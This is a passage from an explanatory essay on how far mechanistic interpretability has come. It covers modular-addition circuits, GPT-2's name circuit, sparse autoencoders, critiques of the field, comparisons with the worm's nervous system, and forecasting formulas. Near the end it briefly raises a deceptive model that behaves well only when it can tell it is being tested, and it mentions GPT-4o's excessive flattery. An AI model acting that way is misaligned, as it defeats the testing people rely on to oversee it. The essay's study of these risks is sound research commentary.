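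Knowing the key frequencies also let the researchers measure how well the network would do with only those frequencies at each stage of training. They found that the clock algorithm had been forming gradually, long before the sudden jump. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers that had been masking the algorithm.

This meets the prediction test and mostly meets the explanation test. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the algorithm "fits on one slide". But the network computes a sixth step size when it places the numbers on circles and then doesn't use it, and Nanda and Lieberum couldn't say why. Nanda also acknowledged on the podcast AXRP (2023) that some of the tests were unusual, because the team ran the network on every possible sum and edited the recorded activations afterwards.

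None of these sources gives the working time, but the dates put a limit on it. The first write-up appeared on 15 August 2022. Nanda writes in *Interlude*, a post on his website, that he had left the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier and had been taking time off and "poking around" at research. So the main work took one person a few months at most, with early help from Tom Lieberum, who noticed the periodic patterns that revealed the algorithm. This estimate excludes the time Nanda spent learning his methods on Anthropic's interpretability team.

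In a review he later added to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he also describes the work as a proof of concept in which interpretability was "unusually easy" because the model was small and the task was clean. The few months he spent on 226,000 weights therefore can't be scaled up in proportion to size to estimate how long a frontier model would take.

### A different algorithm for the same task

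Six months after Nanda's paper, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network can produce a different algorithm from the clock-face one. They trained two networks to add on a 59-hour clock. One was a standard one-layer transformer like Nanda's. In the other, they held the attention step constant so that it couldn't help with multiplying.

The two networks work differently, but both put the numbers on a circle, so an analysis that stopped there would have missed the difference. The network with fixed attention takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle, instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock, 8 and 7 add up to 3, and their average lies at 225°. The average of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies at 45°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Every pair that adds up to 3 has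 its average on that line, so the network only has to find which line the average is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. The two algorithms therefore predict different scores:

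$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. The researchers isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, against about 75 per cent for the Clock. With only one circle the network got 32.8 per cent of its sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. The factor is close to zero for different pairs of inputs on each circle, so several circles together can handle pairs that one circle cannot.

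Nanda's account of his own network still holds, but other networks don't all do modular addition the same way. When Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, the networks switched sharply between two algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza. Some ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used arrangements that weren't circles.

People have since disagreed about how different these solutions are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, trained on sums written as pictures. So there may be a common principle, but a researcher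 still has to check how each new network applies it. Even for a very simple design, a one-layer network with no attention, the solution described in *An interactive introduction to grokking* took 18 months to find, which surprised its writer because so many people were looking.

### One circuit in GPT-2

Modular addition has an exact answer that mathematicians already had the tools to describe, but language is messier. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain, from input to output, one narrow skill in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with more than 100 million weights.

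The task is to choose the right name to continue a sentence. After "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the next word should be "Ann". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. A simple rule for the task is to find the names, drop any that appears twice, and give the one that's left. The question was whether the network does anything like this.

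Wang's team worked backwards from the output. Using a form of activation patching, they replaced the activity along one route at a time with activity from a matching sentence that had three unrelated names in it. If the network's preference for the right name dropped sharply, that route mattered. They then tested what fed into that route, and so on back towards the input.

Their final circuit (the part of a network responsible for one behaviour) has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. An attention head is a component that looks back at earlier words and copies information from them. The 26 heads fall into seven types:

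| Type of head | What it does in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | Record at "went" that the word before it was "Tom" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "Tom", look back to the first one and note its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "Tom", look back to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "Tom" |
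| Name movers | Look back at the remaining name, "Ann", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

Wang's team discovered the backups when they disabled all the name movers at once and the circuit's performance fell by only 5 per cent. They guess that training caused this by switching off random parts of the network, which rewarded spare capacity. An adult worm that loses its AVD neurons can also still back away from a touch. In both cases, a researcher who removed one part and saw no change would be wrong to conclude that the part did nothing.

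Induction heads were already familiar. As Nanda explains on AXRP, an induction head finds the last time the current word appeared and predicts whatever came next, so "James" leads to "Bond" if "James Bond" came up earlier. Researchers at Anthropic had found these heads in models of up to about 13 billion weights, which is encouraging because an explanation that carries over from one model to the next saves time. But in GPT-2's circuit they mostly signal the *position* of the repeated name rather than predicting the next word, so recognizing them was not enough to know what they did there.

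### What the checks found missing

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by disabling everything outside it. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the model's average preference for the right name. A smaller circuit that left out the backups and the negative name movers came even closer to the full model, so matching the output did not prove that they had found all the parts.

Wang's team therefore added a harder test. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them, a researcher who finds one will get a perfect match but miss half the machinery. To catch this, the team removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. It did when the heads were random or all of one type. But when a search program chose heads to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 87 per cent of the model's original preference.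 So the circuit fails the strictest version of the test, and the sets of heads that exposed the failure had no obvious meaning.

The circuit led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. In passages such as "Ann and Tom went to the park. Ann had a good day. Tom gave a ball to", GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent normally. An extra mention of "Tom" in the same place did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

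uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the sentences on which the circuit and the model disagreed most, over a million combinations of inputs. The worst cases often had one person giving another a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit are dormant in most sentences and become active in romantic ones. Averages hide this kind of gap, because romantic objects make up a small part of the test sentences. Their test was harsher than the original, since it filled the rest of the model with activity from sentences about different places and objects, but the romantic cases are ordinary English and a full explanation would cover them.

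They tested two other published circuits the same way. One, which makes GPT-2 complete a range of years with a later year, did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's.

Other results are also mixed. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues ran formal tests on six circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand passed, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria "to varying degrees". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that GPT-2 reuses the name circuit, with a few added connections, on variations of the task that Wang's team hadn't studied.

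The size of the circuit also depends on how closely it must match the network's behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) revisits the name task in a network with the same 144 heads. In that network, a modest number of connections reproduces 85 to 90 per cent of the behaviour, but reproducing nearly all of it takes a much larger circuit. If this is typical, explaining the last tenth of a behaviour may take more work than explaining the rest.

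Four years on, the name circuit is still only a partial explanation. Wang and colleagues listed what they didn't understand, including what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend and what the model's main components other than attention heads contribute. The circuit also covers only one grammatical behavior among GPT-2 small's many abilities.

### Features and superposition

Researchers who moved on to larger models found that a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so listing what each unit does explains little. Most researchers now look instead for *features*, which are patterns of activity across many units that stand for something a person could name, such as "this text is in French".

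The leading explanation for the muddle is *superposition*: a network stores more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Two units can hold three features if each feature is a direction, with the three directions 120° apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Sport | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Anger | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features (French, sport and anger), so it looks meaningless on its own. But if a text is only about sport, the two units' activations are −0.5 and 0.87. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a feature's row and adding the products gives that feature's value. Sport gets 1, French and anger both get −0.5, and if the network replaces negatives with zero, only sport remains. For a text in French about sport, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, so French and sport each get 0.5, half their true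 value. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are active at once.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much wider network used to undo the overlap. It turns the model's activations into a long list of candidate features, then rebuilds the original activations from the list. It is trained to rebuild them accurately while keeping nearly all the candidates at zero. If it works, each candidate that switches on stands for one recognisable thing. A person or another language model then has to work out what that thing is from the texts that activate the candidate.

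Features give researchers better parts to study but don't show how those parts interact. An *attribution graph* shows the interactions for one input at a time. To build one, researchers replace some of the model's original units with features and trace how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next word. They then test the graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph implies.

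### Production models

The early attempts on larger models used the methods that had worked on GPT-2. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied them to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to study how it picks the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The methods still worked at that size, revealing a small set of components that produce the letter and evidence that some of them track something like "the third item in the list". But when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random labels, the explanation covered only part of what the components did, so it failed the prediction test on the new format.

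Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", so the model was going through an intermediate step and not just recalling a phrase. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as predicted.

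Anthropic's researchers reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the share could be lower for prompts picked at random. Each graph covers one prompt, and they stressed that even the successful ones capture a small part of what the model does. The figure therefore doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model. Anthropic said that a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. Explaining a model this way would mean repeating that work for every kind of input that matters, unless the same circuits keep reappearing.

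### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and others at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to zero during training, so that each unit had few connections. For each simple task, they then stripped the network down to the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they got from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Disabling only the few units in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task. GPT-2's name circuit was much less tidy and had backup components.

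*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary transformers, and that the zero weights need no explanation. This is the closest anyone has come to understanding a language model part by part, as a repairman understands a radio.

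These models are small, specially trained, and keep only some of an ordinary model's ability, so studying them reveals little directly about existing frontier models. Gao's team tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate the activity of one into that of the other. If bridges worked at scale, researchers could study the sparse model to learn about the original, though they would also have to show that the sparse model doesn't leave out the behaviour they were worried about.

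### The sceptics' list

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott look at this record and see a failed programme. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they go through methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

| Method | What went wrong, on their account |
| --- | --- |
| Feature visualisation: images that show what activates a unit in an image classifier | Units often respond to unrelated things, and typical images are hard to make sense of |
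| Saliency maps: highlighting the parts of an input that mattered | In a 2020 test, the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values |
| Finding the sentences that most activate a unit in BERT, a language model | The pattern vanished when researchers used a different collection of text |
| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla | Months of intensive work gave a partial explanation |
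| Sparse autoencoders | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind cut back its work on them in March 2025 |

The saliency result is the most damaging. If a method gives much the same picture for a trained network and a partly scrambled one, the picture can't show much about what the network learned. Creamer used the same control on the worm, and interpretability researchers should have used it from the start.

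Sparse autoencoder features did worse than a simple classifier at sorting harmful messages from harmless ones. Simple classifiers do well at this task, so the result doesn't show that the features weren't real. But if researchers had found the concepts the model uses, "harmful request" should be among them, and using it should work at least as well as the simple classifier. The result is evidence against the claim that current sparse autoencoders find the right features, and weaker evidence against the idea that there are features to find.

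Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could explain a frontier model's behaviour in a paragraph, because its weights take up terabytes and it wouldn't have needed to be so big if its behaviour were that simple. The modular addition network is a counterexample to the simplest form of this argument, since its 226,000 weights were explained on one slide. An explanation can also be longer than a paragraph. The explanation of the 6502 fills a manual, and engineers manage by learning it in layers. But addition compresses well because it has a formula, while much of what a language model has learned is probably a mass of separate facts and exceptions that no formula will shorten.

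Their stronger argument is that a short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases, and a model's dangerous behaviour is likely to be among the unusual cases. GPT-2's trouble with kisses and necklaces is a harmless example of such a case. They recommend studying larger patterns of activity and using them to control models directly, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives.

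Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists study much harder systems without giving up. He also disputes that the returns have been negligible, and gives examples of interpretability findings that led to better models, such as the work on induction heads, which led to new architectures. These are real engineering benefits, but they don't show that anyone can explain a whole model.

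Potts mostly agrees with the sceptics about safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. He writes that he still has no success story to point to.

Nanda's change of view is harder to dismiss than the list, because he produced the best explanation in the record and went on to run DeepMind's interpretability team. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models fully. He thought that identifying most of the concepts a model uses, most of the time, would still be useful alongside other safety methods. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said his team now prefers work that it can check against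 concrete tasks on current models. His example was Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model can tell when someone is testing it. In that study, adding a pattern to the model's activations (activation steering) worked better than more elaborate methods.

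## Where the worm and artificial networks differ

Nanda had access to every weight of the models he studied when he gave up hoping for a complete explanation. Worm researchers have never been in that position. This is how far people have got with each system on the four tests:

| System | Complete map | Simulation that behaves like the original | Prediction for new inputs or damage | Explanation a person can follow |
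| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | Nearly, but without signs and strengths | No | For parts, such as touch, some motor neurons, and signals in immobilised worms | For a few short circuits |
| 6502 microprocessor | Yes | Yes, exact | Yes, by running the simulation | Yes, from engineers; neuroscience's methods found only fragments |
| Fruit fly | One brain, without gap junctions and with many synapses missing | No | For parts, such as feeding, grooming and motion detection | For a few short circuits |
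| Small network that does modular addition | Yes | Yes, exact | Yes | Nearly complete |
| Frontier model | Yes, for its developer | Yes, exact | For any input the developer runs, but not for all possible inputs | For fragments |

After forty years, worm researchers still don't have a working simulation or a full map of the worm's connections with their signs and strengths. An AI developer has both on the day training ends. Much of the delay came from developing tools to measure the worm's neurons, and AI researchers can skip that step.

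Jonas and Kording had a perfect map and an exact simulation of a microprocessor, and their analyses still explained very little, so complete access to an artificial network may help less than one might expect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, compares a network's weights to a compiled program. A compiler turns code that people can read into machine instructions, usually without the names and comments. Someone with only the compiled file can run the program and look at every instruction without knowing how the program works.

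### Olah's list of advantages

Olah had earlier made the optimistic case in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note on six advantages that made his job seem much easier than a neuroscientist's. He said he knew little about neuroscience, and he was writing about brains in general, not the worm. The worm's history is therefore a fair test of those advantages.

A researcher can record how every unit in an artificial network responds to millions of inputs, without noise, and can return to the same unchanged units for more recordings. Worm researchers could not do this, which was probably their biggest handicap. Even the Princeton atlas measured some pairs of neurons only once.

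The next advantage Olah lists is that researchers know an artificial network's weights as well as its connections. The worm's wiring diagram lacked the signs and strengths of the connections, and it also didn't show how the neurons behave over time. Creamer's model probably did well because it could learn both. Olah mentions only briefly that researchers also know the exact rule each artificial unit follows. Judging by the worm, knowing that rule may help as much as knowing the weights.

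The third advantage applies mainly to image networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in a picture. Olah counted about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain, so his team could study each unit. Lappalainen and colleagues exploited similar repetition in the fly's visual system. The worm has much less repetition, since its 302 neurons fall into 118 classes. A language model reuses its weights for every word of a text, but it still has far too many distinct units to study one by one.

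Feature visualisation, the fourth advantage, has held up worst. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it strongly activates a chosen unit. Whatever appears in the image is there because it made the unit more active, so the method separates what causes the activity from what merely coincides with it. Hendrycks and Hiscott complain that the images are often hard to interpret. Knowing what activates a unit also doesn't establish what the unit contributes to behaviour. The worm's neuron PVM, for example, responds to gentle touch, but the worm escapes normally without it.

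Interventions can answer that second question, and they are much easier in an artificial network. Chalfie had to kill cells permanently with a laser in living worms. In an artificial network, a researcher can switch off any unit or set it to any value, then undo the change. Researchers can also rebuild part of a network. Olah cites work by Nick Cammarata and others, who rewrote a large chunk of a network from scratch and spliced it into the original. This is a stricter check than disabling the part, because the replacement has to do everything the original did.

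The last advantage Olah lists for artificial networks is that everyone can study the same one. He and his collaborators all knew that a particular unit in InceptionV1, 4c:447, detects cars, and they had thousands of similar facts to build on. He wrote that neuroscientists can't return to each other's neurons because every brain is different. That is true of mice, but any laboratory can find the neuron VA3 in its own worms. The worm is still at a disadvantage, because its wiring varies between animals and researchers have to combine data from many of them, but the gap is much smaller than Olah implies.

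In a discussion of *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, a commenter who has worked in neuroscience added that AI researchers also have the advantage of knowing the exact procedure and data used to train a network. Another commenter pointed out that researchers can watch a network change throughout its training. Nanda did this to trace how the clock algorithm formed.

In a 2026 video keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than the brain, so if people can't work out the models, they probably can't work out the brain either. He asked the audience to help, and told them they had "two to three years" to make a difference to AI's impact. He asked the organisers not to post the recording, so the best public account is an attendee's, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*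 (2026).

Failing on the easier system would be a bad sign for the harder one, but Olah's argument doesn't work in reverse. The failure to simulate a worm implies much less about language models, because most of the measurements of the worm were missing.

The attendee agreed with Olah's reasoning but thought he had misjudged his audience. Many of the scientists who wanted to study intelligence had already left for AI, while those who wanted to understand animals had stayed. The attendee was "probably still more interested in worm intelligence than the superhuman variety". One hostile question to Olah drew applause. AI researchers may have trouble recruiting the people with the most experience studying networks that nobody designed.

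### What makes a frontier model harder

The most obvious difficulty is size. The largest American developers generally don't publish the sizes of their models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, nearly all of them weights.

| Network | Connections | Compared with the worm |
| --- | --- | --- |
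| Worm (Varshney's diagram) | 8,693 contacts | 1 |
| Network that does modular addition | About 226,000 weights | 26 times |
| Fly's brain (published map) | 54.5 million synapses | About 6,300 times |
| GPT-2 small | More than 100 million weights | More than 11,000 times |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion weights | About 320 million times |

A real neuron does more than add up its inputs, so a contact between two neurons isn't equivalent to a weight in an artificial network. Haspel and colleagues allowed for 10,000 properties per neuron, or about 3 million numbers for the whole worm. Kimi K3 has more than 900,000 times that many parameters.

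Kimi K3 contains many sub-networks and uses a few of them for each word or word-fragment, so only 104 billion of its weights, less than 4 per cent, are active at a time. That makes any single output easier to trace, but different inputs use different sub-networks, so an explanation of the whole model has to cover all of them.

Spending one second on each of Kimi K3's weights, day and night, would take about 89,000 years. The number of weights matters less if machines can do the work, as they did for most of the tracing of the fly's brain, or if a few explanations cover many parts of the network. Nobody has yet shown that either is possible for a whole language model.

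Frontier models also lack a natural unit to study. A biologist can kill one of the worm's neurons and often get a clear result, but a single neuron in a language model often mixes several meanings. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* quotes Anthropic researchers who wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Researchers have to find better units before they can do the equivalent of Chalfie's experiments.

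The units also have no names that carry over from one model to the next. Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on the same task and got different algorithms, so it would be surprising if unit 500 of one language model did the same job as unit 500 of another. But Olah has found that image networks with different designs often learn some of the same units, connected in the same way, and induction heads appear in language models of many sizes. A researcher who knows to look for such parts can probably find them in a new model faster than the first person did.

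Artificial networks are also replaced quickly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic published its attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. By July 2026, NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* compared new models with Anthropic's Fable and reported that Chinese companies were releasing models faster. The worm hasn't changed like this, so biologists in 2025 could still build on Chalfie's circuit from 1985. AI researchers could spend ten years on one old model, since its weights don't decay. But people usually most want to understand the newest model, and an explanation of its predecessor is only partly useful for that.

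### Whether brains are more modular

Some people who know brains well think artificial networks are harder to understand in one important respect. Training can put a function almost anywhere in an artificial network, or spread it over several layers, and retraining may put it somewhere else. A brain has specialised regions, such as the substantia nigra, a small area deep in the brain that helps control movement, which is in the same place in everyone and does much the same job in other species. Neurons also can't move their connections far, so after a stroke, nearby tissue takes over some of the lost functions, but distant tissue can't.

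*The case for radical optimism about interpretability* gives a reason to expect this difference. Long or widespread computations use more of a brain's energy, which favors keeping computation concentrated. Knowing roughly what a region does then helps researchers guess what its neurons are doing.

Fixed wiring doesn't seem to guarantee fixed functions, since an artificial network's wiring is fixed too and training changes only the strengths of the connections. It is less clear that very capable systems have to be less modular. The animals people consider most intelligent do have a lot of flexible tissue, such as the cortex, but the cortex's regions are less interchangeable than people often assume. The visual area, for example, is at the back of nearly everyone's head.

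The worm doesn't offer much support for the modular view, since Emmons found no clear circuits in its nerve ring. If brains have an advantage here, it is probably larger in animals with more distinct regions. AI developers can also build more modular networks. Forcing most of the weights to zero, as Gao's team did, is one way to limit how far a computation can spread, though so far it has made the model somewhat less capable.

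### What mathematics proves about finding circuits

Olah's list covers how easily researchers can get data. Searching the data for an explanation also takes work. Computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, can help measure that work.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies this theory to multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of every transformer. One problem it studies is how to find a set of units, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network for one input when every other unit is off. The obvious method is to try every set. There are about a million sets in a network of 20 units and about $8 \times 10^{90}$ in a network of 302 units, the number of neurons in the worm.

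Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids such explosive growth in every case, and most experts believe that none exists. The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit sought is small. If the experts are right, no efficient method can even guarantee a circuit only slightly larger than the smallest one.

That problem concerns a single input. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still. Anyone can check a proposed circuit for one input by running it once, but checking a circuit for every input means ruling out a mismatch on an enormous number of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can look right on the test data and fail elsewhere, as GPT-2's name circuit did on sentences about kisses and necklaces. The choice of test data also affects which circuit a method finds.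 *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which a standard method found markedly different circuits when researchers changed only the wording of the prompts.

An easier goal is to find a working circuit with at least one unit it needs. The whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so if researchers remove units one at a time in any order, the circuit must break at some point. To find such a point quickly, they can start by removing the first half of the units. If the rest still works, they remove more in the next test, and if it doesn't, they remove fewer. Each test halves the range, so about ten tests are enough for 1,000 units. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of units that do nothing useful.

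Most automatic methods used in practice remove one component at a time and keep the change if the behaviour is preserved. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how this can leave unnecessary components in place. In a simplified version, three units feed an output that is on when an odd number of them are on. Unit A copies the second of two inputs, while B and C both copy the first and so cancel each other out. A could therefore produce the output alone. But removing any one unit changes the output, so a method that tries one removal at a time will keep all three.

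Hadad and colleagues also developed methods that prove a circuit matches the full network over a continuous range of inputs, such as every slightly altered version of a picture. Circuits found by standard methods failed under tiny changes to the input. These proofs are better evidence than tests on a sample of inputs, but each covers only the chosen range, and the experiments used standard image networks, not language models.

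In an earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi and colleagues attacked the idea that full access to a network is a shortcut to understanding it, which they call "folklore". This is a good objection to treating Olah's list as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that networks are harder to understand than brains. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, argue that the same kind of hardness would remain in the study of cognitive systems even without the practical obstacles. A fully measured worm would therefore present its own version of the search problem.

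The proofs also cover only the worst case. They show that no efficient method works on every network, but trained networks might have an orderly structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also show that the single-input problem can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions. Satisfiability is hard in the worst case too, but existing programs solve many practical examples reasonably well.

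More importantly, a useful explanation doesn't have to identify the smallest possible circuit. Nanda explained the modular addition network by recognising sines and cosines in its activity, not by searching through sets of units, and his account is useful even though the network contains a leftover step size it doesn't use. The theorems are best read as a reason not to expect an automatic method that is guaranteed to work on every network. They are little help in estimating how long it would take to explain one particular model well enough for one purpose.

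### Whether a short explanation exists

A perfect search would still fail if there were no short explanation to find. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that advanced AI probably has none, using an idea called computational irreducibility. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without simulating the time in between. An irreducible system has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what it will do is to run it.

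According to the post, ecosystems and brains are like this, and an advanced AI system interacting with the world probably will be too. Having the weights wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the system's complexity rather than missing data. The post cites the Human Brain Project as a cautionary tale, although one commenter replied that its failure could just as easily be due to bad management and overoptimistic goals.

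The best reply in the discussion is that some useful predictions don't require simulating the whole system. Someone who knows roughly how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, works can predict that it will probably win, even though nobody can say which moves it will make without running it. Similarly, people predict one another quite well from goals and habits, without simulating anyone's brain. The important questions for safety, such as whether a model is deceiving its users, may be of this kind.

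The author largely accepted this but doubted that researchers could read a network's intentions from its internals in a way that would still hold in a new environment. Another commenter replied that no science except fundamental physics offers that sort of guarantee. Chemists predict new cases well and ecologists predict them badly, and it is hard to know in advance whether interpretability will be more like chemistry or ecology. Classifying systems as either reducible or irreducible ignores this range.

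AI researchers haven't settled the matter either. In *Interpretability* (2026), Josh Batson, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, compares trained networks to biological systems, which have robust structures as well as idiosyncrasies and accidents of history. He says his field lacks a strong theory of how training produces these structures. That makes a compact theory of a whole frontier model seem far off, but it doesn't rule out reliable answers to narrower questions.

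Biologists have answered a few questions about the worm without explaining all of its behavior. For example, Chalfie could predict how killing touch cells would change the worm's escape without an account of smell or egg-laying.

An AI researcher who wants to know whether a model will deceive people has a harder job, because the answer has to hold in situations nobody has tested. Running the model more often only partly solves this, since a deceptive model might behave well whenever it could tell it was being tested. A coarse prediction would be enough only if the researcher had reason to think it covers the rare cases.

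## From the cases to an estimate in years

Forecasters have a formula for goals that people have pursued for years without reaching them. If they have tried for $T$ years, the chance that they will succeed within the next $t$ years is

$$\frac{t}{T+t}$$

The worm's wiring diagram came out forty years ago. If we count from then, the chance that someone will build a simulation that behaves like the worm within the next ten years is 10/(40 + 10), or 20 per cent. The formula depends on several assumptions, some of which are clearly false for the worm.

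### Where the formula comes from

The formula is a version of a rule by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for repeated trials, such as a surgeon's attempts at a new operation. After $S$ successes in $T$ trials, the rule puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at $(S+1)/(T+2)$, which is above zero even if every trial so far has failed.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that the rule doesn't work well for goals people pursue continuously, because it is unclear what counts as one trial. If each decade since 1986 is a trial, work on the worm has failed four times and the chance of success in the next decade is 1/6, or 17 per cent. If each year is a trial, the chance over the next ten years is 19.6 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on trial length by making the trials shorter and shorter until time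 is continuous, which gives exactly 20 per cent.

The continuous version assumes that success arrives at a constant but unknown rate of $\lambda$ per year, so the chance of seeing no success for $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Before looking at the record, the forecaster treats every rate as equally plausible. Years of failure then make the high rates less plausible, because a high rate would probably have produced a success by now. After $T$ years, the weight on each rate is $Te^{-\lambda T}$. Averaging over all the rates gives the chance of $t$ more years of failure:

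$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; T e^{-\lambda T}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

The chance of success must therefore be the same every year. It wasn't for the worm, because biologists couldn't record most of its neurons at once until about 2013. The forecaster must also know nothing else about the problem. And the goal must be possible, because the formula gives a chance close to 100 per cent for any goal if $t$ is long enough. A forecaster who thinks the goal has only a 50 per cent chance of being possible should halve the result.

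Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is too optimistic when people have good reason to expect a long wait and haven't been trying for long. In 1987, a year after the diagram came out, it would have given a 91 per cent chance of a working simulation by 1997. The formula does better after a longer record. In 2011, Dalrymple gave himself a 76 per cent chance of finishing by June 2014, while the formula would have given about 10 per cent.

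The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula differently. Suppose someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its existence. There is an even chance that this moment falls in the second half, which would make the thing's future shorter than its past. In general, the chance that its future will last at least $Y$ times as long as its past is $1/(1+Y)$, and setting $Y = t/T$ gives the formula above.

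*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of Gott's argument, concludes that his key step "has no justification in probability theory". The statement about halves is true for someone who doesn't yet know how old the thing is. Someone who knows its age has to combine that with what they know about how long such things usually last. Gott's formula leaves this out, so it gives a woman of 90 an even chance of living to 180. A 2008 follow-up with the same main title also concludes that the statement, though trivially true, doesn't justify a prediction from a known age.

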